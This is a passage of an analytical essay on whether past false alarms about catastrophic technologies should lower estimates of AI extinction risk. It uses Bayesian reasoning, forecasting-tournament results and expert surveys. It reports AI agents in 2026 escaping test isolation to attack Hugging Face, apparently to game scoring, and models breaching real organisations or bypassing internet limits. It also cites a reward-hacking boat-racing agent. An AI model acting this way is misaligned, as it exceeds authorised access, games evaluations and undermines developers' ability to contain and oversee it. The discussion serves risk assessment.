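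This is probably too pessimistic, because a flawed safety argument does not make a disaster plausible. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter must be stable, strangelets must be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider must produce strangelets that survive being slowed down and then grow without limit. If each of these five conditions still had only a 10% chance of being true after the safety argument had failed, and the conditions were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 1 in 100,000. But a single mistake about strange matter could mean that several of them are true together, and then multiplying the five figures would understate the danger.

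Another objection is that the formula could be used to forbid anything, since no argument that dropping a pencil is harmless can be perfectly certain. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it. The formula matters only where someone has described a plausible mechanism.

Having several arguments for safety also reduces the chance that the conclusion depends on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments helped in this way, although they share some physics and so are not fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

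The same formula weakens very confident predictions of doom. Suppose someone argues that there is a 99% chance AI will kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, the overall probability falls to about 80%. The correction usually matters less for estimates that are neither very high nor very low.

### Comparing these fears with AI

The fear of igniting the atmosphere was a false alarm, and as far as anyone can tell, the three fears about colliders were too. Sceptics can fairly add them to the list of failed predictions. The colliders' years of safe operation add little to the sceptics' case, because the Earth would very probably have survived even if the risk had been as high as 1 in 100,000.

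But physicists dismissed these dangers by calculating how fast hot air loses energy and by observing old stars, not because earlier predictions of doom had failed. Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions that people feared would cause extinction gives 0.5/(4 + 1), or 10%, for the next case after four false alarms. The physicists arrived at far lower probabilities. For someone who has checked the calculation in LA-602, the record of failed predictions adds almost nothing to the case that the air will not burn.

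The 1942 episode also shows that a warning from a leading expert inside a project can be false. Teller knew as much about fusion as almost anyone, so his colleagues took him seriously, but they changed his mind by checking the physics. Hinton and Hubinger's expertise is likewise a good reason to check their warnings, but it doesn't establish that the warnings are true.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable safety review of AI. Such a review would have to set out the steps necessary for AI to kill everyone and show that at least one is impossible or extremely unlikely. Companies test their systems for dangerous behaviour, but no accepted theory predicts from these tests how a much more capable system will behave. AI also has no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because machines more capable than people have not already occurred in nature billions of times with results we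 can observe. A collider is a single machine that its owners can leave switched off until a review is finished, whereas many companies are developing AI at once, and a review of one system may not apply to the next.

Sceptics can reply that the people warning about AI are to blame for the lack of a similar calculation. Teller named the nuclei, the reaction and the energy it would release, so Bethe could work out whether the air would burn. Vermeer, Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing in forecasts of extinction by AI that anyone could test or calculate in this way. Anyone can make a baseless fear impossible to refute by keeping it too vague to calculate, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence that such a fear is true.

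This is a good reason not to raise the probability of catastrophe merely because nobody has ruled it out. But it isn't a reason to lower the probability, since a danger can be real before anyone can describe it precisely. People still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and as Price points out, doing nothing is one of their options. Without a safety argument, the formula leaves only the probability that people would give to a catastrophe if there were no such argument, and they already disagree about that probability.

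A risk can also be usefully checked without a settled theory. Models of strange matter gave widely different predictions about its stability and charge, but physicists could still put an upper limit on the risk by asking what the sky would look like if strangelets were dangerous. People who warn about AI could similarly make their claim easier to check by saying what they expect to see in AI systems well before a catastrophe and what result would make them less worried.

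## How warnings and assurances about AI have fared so far

People have made claims about whether AI is dangerous for more than 60 years, so some can already be checked. These claims are the narrowest reference class available, and they include warnings about AI as well as assurances from people who built it.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, gave one of the first expert warnings. In a speech in late 1959, he recalled the writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule people. This had not happened yet, but Wiener thought rapid progress was bringing it closer. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot fully have both.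 In an article he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, he had predicted that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask. He also expected mass unemployment and factories with almost no workers.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied that a machine "is not a genie". He wrote that it had no will and that nothing came out of it that people had not put in.

Freethink concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is right about mass unemployment, but he gave no date for machines outwitting their masters, so that warning could still come true. He was right that machines can follow instructions too literally. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

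Samuel's assurance has also had a mixed record. He was right that computers in 1960 had no will of their own. But he had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, so a machine could already produce something its programmer had not knowingly put in.

### The charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. People who make this charge often begin with GPT-2, an OpenAI program that could continue any text a user typed. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

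OpenAI described its delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model as an experiment and did not predict a catastrophe, but sceptics remember GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. OpenAI's concern about misuse was probably a false alarm for GPT-2 itself, though people later used more capable models in the ways OpenAI had feared.

The open letters of 2023 are harder to score. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Hassabis signed followed in May. Neither included a prediction that a catastrophe would happen by a certain date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, came closer to a prediction in *Time* that spring. He wrote that if anyone built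 a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. Nobody has built such a system, so his prediction has not failed.

People can ask for a precaution without predicting a disaster, as when someone wants fire escapes in a building but doesn't expect a fire this year. But asking for an expensive precaution implies that the danger is probable enough to justify it, and experience can be evidence against that.

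The clearest example is a limit proposed in 2023 by The Future Society, a policy organisation. It wanted strict rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, and said that such models could threaten humanity's existence if they pursued seriously wrong aims. Meta had already released a model above that limit, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and developers have since trained well over 100 more. If each of 100 models had carried an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk of several per cent per model, but almost none against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Few people would accept strict rules for every model of that size because of so small a risk, so the limit was too low and sceptics can fairly cite it.

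### The search for a failed prediction

Around the start of 2025, an essayist who shares the concern about AI looked for a specific, dated prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false. The essayist found none in five published accusations of crying wolf, and asking for examples on Twitter produced none either. People replied with complaints about GPT-2, The Future Society's limit and Yudkowsky. One person said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that any model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations could suddenly cause extinction, but the essayist could not confirm that the group had said this.

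This is weak evidence that no such predictions exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the essayist's followers were already sympathetic. A better search would have started with old books, interviews and forum posts.

The standard was also easy for warners to meet. Someone who never gives a date cannot fail it, and neither can someone who exaggerates what has already happened. In a comment on the essay, one researcher said a popular Twitter account had made his team's controlled experiment sound like a real-world escape attempt by an AI. Such exaggerations can make people distrust warnings, even when the exaggerations contain no prediction.

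The essayist does accept that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to conclude that the people who worry about AI cried wolf.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky once made a dated prediction of extinction that failed, though it was about nanotechnology. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, described it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and would by default kill everyone. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. He saw such an AI as the best protection against nanotechnology at the time, but later decided that AI was the main danger.

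Garfinkel concluded that people in the field were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was very young at the time and has since rejected much of what he wrote. Garfinkel's list consists of failures, so it cannot show how often Yudkowsky is right, but it shows that he could be confident and badly wrong about when a technology would arrive and who would build it. That is a reason not to accept his present confidence on trust, though it is much weaker evidence against his arguments, which other people can check.

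Eliezer Yudkowsky now mostly refuses to predict when AI will become dangerous. This protects him from getting another date wrong, but it also makes his warnings harder to test. One exception is his 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has given its critics much more to examine. In April 2025 he and four others, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. It has two endings, and in the one Wennerberg quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

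The AI 2027 scenario contains many numbers that readers can check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a milestone the scenario placed two years away would take about three. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credited the scenario with predicting that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would improve greatly at coding and research while their commercial success remained uneven.

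The 65% is an average of very different results. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but AI's boost to research had reached only 17%. This boost drives the rest of the scenario, so a sceptic could reasonably care more about the 17%.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

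The largest change followed a 5 November report by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying how AI affects Anthropic's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

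According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. Kokotajlo and Lifland now calculate that, if METR is right, the boost from AI is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Lifland's median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027.

So the scenario's most important quantity went from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year, largely because of one report. Outsiders cannot check much of that report because, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of what remains is hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the pace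 of progress only doubled, either they were overestimating or progress is limited mostly by work that AI does not speed up.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters rely on the wrong measure. He looks at how long a person would need for the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On METR's test tasks, this had reached about four hours by early 2026. For real work inside AI companies, he estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

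Naam acknowledges that the scenario used METR's scale and that its creators had said real work might differ. His comparison is therefore a stronger argument against using test results as a guide to real work than against the scenario's numbers. It is also compatible with METR's finding, because a system that often fails at long tasks alone can still save time for someone who checks its work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them.

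Another forecast of this kind has done fairly well so far. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a 2024 essay that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post named after the essay, graded eight of the essay's main predictions. It rated three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong.

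### Capability forecasts and catastrophe forecasts

People who expected slow progress have a record too. Participants in the 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' 0.38% also answered short-term questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported the probabilities participants had assigned to results that AI achieved by mid-2025.

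| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating it. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people tended to overestimate progress in a different set of forecasts.

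Correct predictions of capability do not establish that a catastrophe will follow. If extinction requires AI that is more capable than people, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{such AI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{such AI})$$

Test scores and dates are mostly evidence about the first factor. Suppose fast progress raises it from 20% to 80%. Someone who puts the second factor at 10% should then raise their estimate of extinction from 2% to 8%, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should raise theirs from 0.02% to 0.08%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of 100.

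The superforecasters' mistakes therefore only partly discredit their 0.38% estimate. If they had given such AI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2100 and now became certain that it would, their estimate would rise to 3.8%. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on extinction, so we cannot use these results to decide which side to trust on that question.

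### The incidents of 2026

Some events of 2026 come closer to testing the second factor. People who warn about AI had long predicted that a capable system would take unauthorised steps to reach a goal and would be hard to contain. Developers, meanwhile, tested their systems' hacking abilities in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

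The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This delay arguably weakens the company's assurances more than the escape does, because a developer cannot contain a system if it does not notice what the system is doing.

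Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company then paused training and other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

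The sceptic Eric Worrall (2026) objects in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". He is right about the size of the harm. A sceptic can also point out that these agents were taking hacking tests, so they were doing what their developers had trained them to do, and that people had made ordinary mistakes in setting up the barriers.

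But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. If METR is right about their aim, this was the kind of failure Wiener described, in which a machine pursues what its owners asked for in a way they did not want. The incidents are also the survivable accidents one would expect if AI systems are hard to control. They confirm the warnings about unauthorised actions and containment, but do not show that an AI would try to take power or that it would succeed.

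To estimate how much the incidents should raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI is going to cause one, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 17%, and one of 0.38% to about 0.7%. The ratio would be higher for someone who had been confident that developers could contain their systems, because they would have thought these incidents unlikely if AI wasn't going to cause a catastrophe.

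In *AI 2027*, an AI first becomes able to escape and survive on its own in January 2027. The agents of July 2026 got out of their test environment, but that is much easier than surviving for long while people try to shut them down.

### The developers' own ratings

OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of danger. A model rated High could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could create new ones. Anthropic uses different thresholds, so the two companies' ratings are not directly comparable.

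| Model | Date in 2026 | Danger | Developer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September | Cyberattacks | Critical |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November | AI that improves itself | High |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | June | New chemical or biological weapons | Threshold not crossed |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Faster AI research | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast |

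The first rating comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The second comes from a newsletter's account of the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model (The Random Archivist, in *2027*). The third comes from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which adds that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who are already well resourced. The fourth comes from Mowshowitz.

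These ratings describe what a model could do, often before the developer adds safeguards, not how likely a catastrophe is. A Critical rating for cyberattacks confirms that people who predicted dangerous hacking abilities were right, but it doesn't show whether the company's safeguards will hold.

Outsiders have started to check the reasoning behind such assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that included a section on the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found in May that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vague, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later METR reported this kind of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had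 not expected it either, so the review had identified a gap in Anthropic's argument without predicting the acceleration.

Anthropic did not dispute the November findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but the redactions also mean the public has to take the most important evidence on trust.

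OpenAI has given one stronger sign that its safety checks can stop a release. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because the model failed to behave as intended. The decision probably lost OpenAI revenue, but it shows that the company had built a flagship model it could not vouch for. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by early December it had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. If these evaluators can publish what they find, later assurances about AI will be easier to judge than the ones made so far.

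## When evidence about the mechanism should outweigh the record

As outside evaluators publish more about how AI systems behave, the history of false alarms should count for less. How much less depends on the quality of that evidence and on how often past false alarms came with evidence that looked just as good.

Suppose a bridge inspector has warned of collapse at 50 bridges, only one of which was unsafe, and now warns about another. Someone who knows only his record should put the chance that he is right at about 2%. If engineers then measure the cracks in the main girder and calculate that it cannot carry the evening traffic, they should close the bridge, even though the inspector has been wrong 49 times. His record was useful only as a clue to the girder's condition, which the engineers have now measured.

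The measurement screens off the record. With C for catastrophe, M for the evidence about the mechanism and R for the record of warnings,

$$P(C \mid M, R) = P(C \mid M)$$

Once someone knows the evidence about the mechanism (M), learning the record of past warnings (R) does not change the probability. This is also true when the record is good. If the engineers had examined the whole bridge and found it sound, a perfect record would be no reason to close it.

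*Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, describes a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and pavement that is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Yudkowsky applies this to experts. A famous geologist's unsupported statement about rocks deserves more trust than a teenage delinquent's, but if both give equally good technical arguments, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's own failed forecast about nanotechnology should matter little to a reader who can fully check his argument about AI.

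To get from a cracked girder to a probability of collapse, the engineers still need a record of what happened to similar girders, or a theory of metal that such cases have confirmed. So evidence about the mechanism can replace the record of warnings, but it has to be combined with a prior. People disagree about what that prior should be for AI, which is the reference class problem again.

### Why the record still counts for something

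Few real cases are as clear as the cracked girder. The inspector may have noticed rusted bolts that nobody measured, in which case his record would still help people decide whether to listen to him. *Read the Sequences* similarly concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and that judging a single step of an argument may take decades of experience.

People also misjudge arguments. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on why sensible people distrust clever reasoning, mentions the argument that we live in a computer simulation and the doomsday argument about humanity's end. The essayist has never heard a coherent refutation of either, but has never met anyone who fully accepts them, and commends this reluctance. Someone who can't tell sound arguments from clever bad ones would find both kinds convincing, so for that person a convincing argument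 is weak evidence.

Past false alarms often came with convincing arguments too. Von Foerster's curve matched the growth of world population for three decades after he published it. The officials who feared swine flu in 1976 could point to a virus that resembled the one from 1918, and to epidemics that seemed to come at regular intervals. Anyone weighing a new warning therefore needs to know how often false warnings have seemed equally convincing.

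### Working through the update

Suppose people have given 1,000 warnings of some kind, of which 20 were true and 980 false. (The 1,000 are warnings here, not technologies as in the earlier invented history, so 2% is the precision.) This record gives the next warning prior odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that this warning comes with evidence about the mechanism, and that 90% of the true warnings had equally convincing evidence. The updated odds then depend on the share of false warnings that had it too, which we can call the look-alike rate.

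| Look-alike rate | True warnings with such evidence | False warnings with such evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the new warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 882 | 1 | 2% |
| 20% | 18 | 196 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 18 | 27% |
| 1% | 18 | about 10 | 90 | 65% |

The record affects this calculation through both the prior and the look-alike rate, which is the share of false warnings that came with evidence this good. A sceptic who points out that most warnings were false has supplied only the prior, and replying that the evidence about AI is convincing doesn't establish the look-alike rate. Starting from a prior of 2%, the probability reaches 10% only if no more than about one in six false warnings came with evidence this good, and 50% only if no more than one in 54 did.

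The cracked girder is the extreme case. False warnings almost never come with measurements showing that a bridge can't hold its traffic, so the inspector's record hardly affects how likely this warning is to be true.

Nobody has measured the look-alike rate for warnings about technology, meaning the share of false warnings that came with evidence as good as that for a given new warning. Existing counts are too small to show that the rate is low. Mazur judged 13 health warnings false. Even if none of them had evidence that good, the true rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 false warnings with no look-alikes among them. Researchers would also have to judge each case as a reader at the time would have, which is hard because a flaw is much easier to see once the prediction has failed.

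### Comparing Ehrlich's evidence with the evidence about AI

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quotes Ehrlich's line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and suggests that a reader might attribute it to Yudkowsky. Both men made alarming claims with great confidence, but that resemblance is little help in judging whether their evidence was equally good.

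Ehrlich's argument was stronger than the argument about AI in one respect. Famines had already killed millions of people, and India had just come close to another, so nobody doubted that mass starvation was possible. Nobody has seen an AI system kill people on that scale. Ehrlich was also right that the world's population would keep growing, but his argument failed at the step from more people to too little food. A careful reader could have doubted that step at the time, because birth rates were already falling and farmers were already planting the new wheat. The look-alike rate therefore depends partly on the reader, since Ehrlich's case was less convincing to someone who checked his assumptions about food and births than to someone who looked only at the population curve.

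The argument about AI also begins with a trend. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander said they would. Pinker, a psychologist, doubted it and argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. Later models solved such problems easily. Alexander also cites research in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

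This is good evidence that AI will become more capable. But the population growth Ehrlich predicted also happened, and the catastrophe didn't follow. False alarms of this type often get the trend right, so a correct trend does little to distinguish the AI case from the population scare.

The incidents of 2026 support only the first step of the argument, that capable systems take actions nobody authorised. The later steps matter more, and the incidents leave them open. One of these steps is that people would fail to correct the problem in time. Ehrlich wrongly made the same assumption in his warnings. Arguments about AI have also misled people before. Garfinkel writes in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that the early case for a fast take-off, meaning a sudden jump to abilities far beyond ours, had significant gaps. Some people changed their minds after others published the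 arguments for a slower take-off.

The look-alike rate is therefore probably low for the narrow claim that AI systems will sometimes act against their developers' wishes, because developers have now seen this happen. For the claim that AI will kill everyone, a rate of 20% seems easier to defend than 1%, because several steps remain untested. The resulting 8% is not an estimate of the risk, because it starts from an invented 2%.

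### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the subject. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify what would change their minds. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

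The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
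|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The two groups' forecasts converged slightly, but little of this was due to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is evidence from a reference class. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They also agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century.

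Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of that would come from the concerned group lowering their forecasts if nobody found such abilities. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of such a finding, and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

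We can't tell from these results how much of the gap came from priors and how much from evidence. The 5% is the share of the gap that one question would close, and the participants did not forecast what they would think if several cruxes came out the same way. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% are odds of about 1 to 830 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of about 200. If the two groups found the evidence equally strong, their priors would have to differ by that factor, and if they shared a prior, the concerned group would have to find the evidence 200 times as strong.

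The participants' reasons suggest that the two groups differed on both the prior and the look-alike rate. The sceptics' prior came from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group's came from the fate of large animals after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and one of them cited Y2K as an example. A concerned participant summarised the sceptics' view as "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong," which is a claim about the look-alike rate. Past false alarms had therefore affected the sceptics' forecasts in both ways the worked example describes.

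It also explains why the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which come with fewer false alarms. They gave little weight to what safety researchers thought. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecast if at least three of five named researchers halved their own estimates. For the concerned group, this question was among the most informative. But each group expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Because the two groups trusted different experts, expert opinion could not settle the disagreements that argument had not resolved.

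The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly, so it does not show how common each view is. It also took place before the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though breaking into a company's servers still falls some way short of surviving attempts at shutdown.

### The 2022 tournament and later surveys

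The collaboration followed the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts and superforecasters to converge on good predictions, but they did not. The median AI expert put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

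By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. On the four AI results already described, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, against the experts' 24.6%. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This gives the sceptics' assumption of slow change only modest support, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, and AI was the subject on which change came faster than people expected.

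The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, that separated the speed of AI progress from the danger. The survey asked a panel about an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. It defined slow progress as AI still being only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

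| Median expert's forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are close to the superforecasters' 2.1% and the experts' 12% in 2022. The speed of progress might therefore account for much of the 2022 gap, although the people and the questions were different. Panel members' forecasts have also been moving towards faster progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

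Superforecasters gave smaller AI disasters a higher probability than experts did, reversing the usual order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. The two groups largely agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but disagree about how much worse it could get. Some panel members expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective rules before a larger one could happen.

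Estimates from other sources vary as widely. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, though only about 10% of the people invited took part. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports lower estimates from AI systems trained or set up to forecast, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

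A reader who can't assess the arguments may reasonably use such surveys as evidence. Someone who has studied the arguments should give the surveys less weight, because most respondents were presumably reacting to the same arguments, and counting both in full would count the same evidence twice.

### When a precaution is worth taking

People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. Suppose a precaution costs K whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, it averts a loss of L, and otherwise it averts nothing. When the danger has probability p, the expected benefit is pL, so the precaution pays if pL is greater than K, or

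$$p > \frac{K}{L}$$

A precaution that costs $1 billion and would avert a $50 billion loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2%. In the worked example, a convincing argument raised the probability to 8% or 65%, depending on the look-alike rate. Both are above 2%, so the precaution is worth taking at either rate. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, and the decision depends on the look-alike rate.

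One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. At today's population, the 1% chance amounts to about 50 million expected deaths. Several other sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high.

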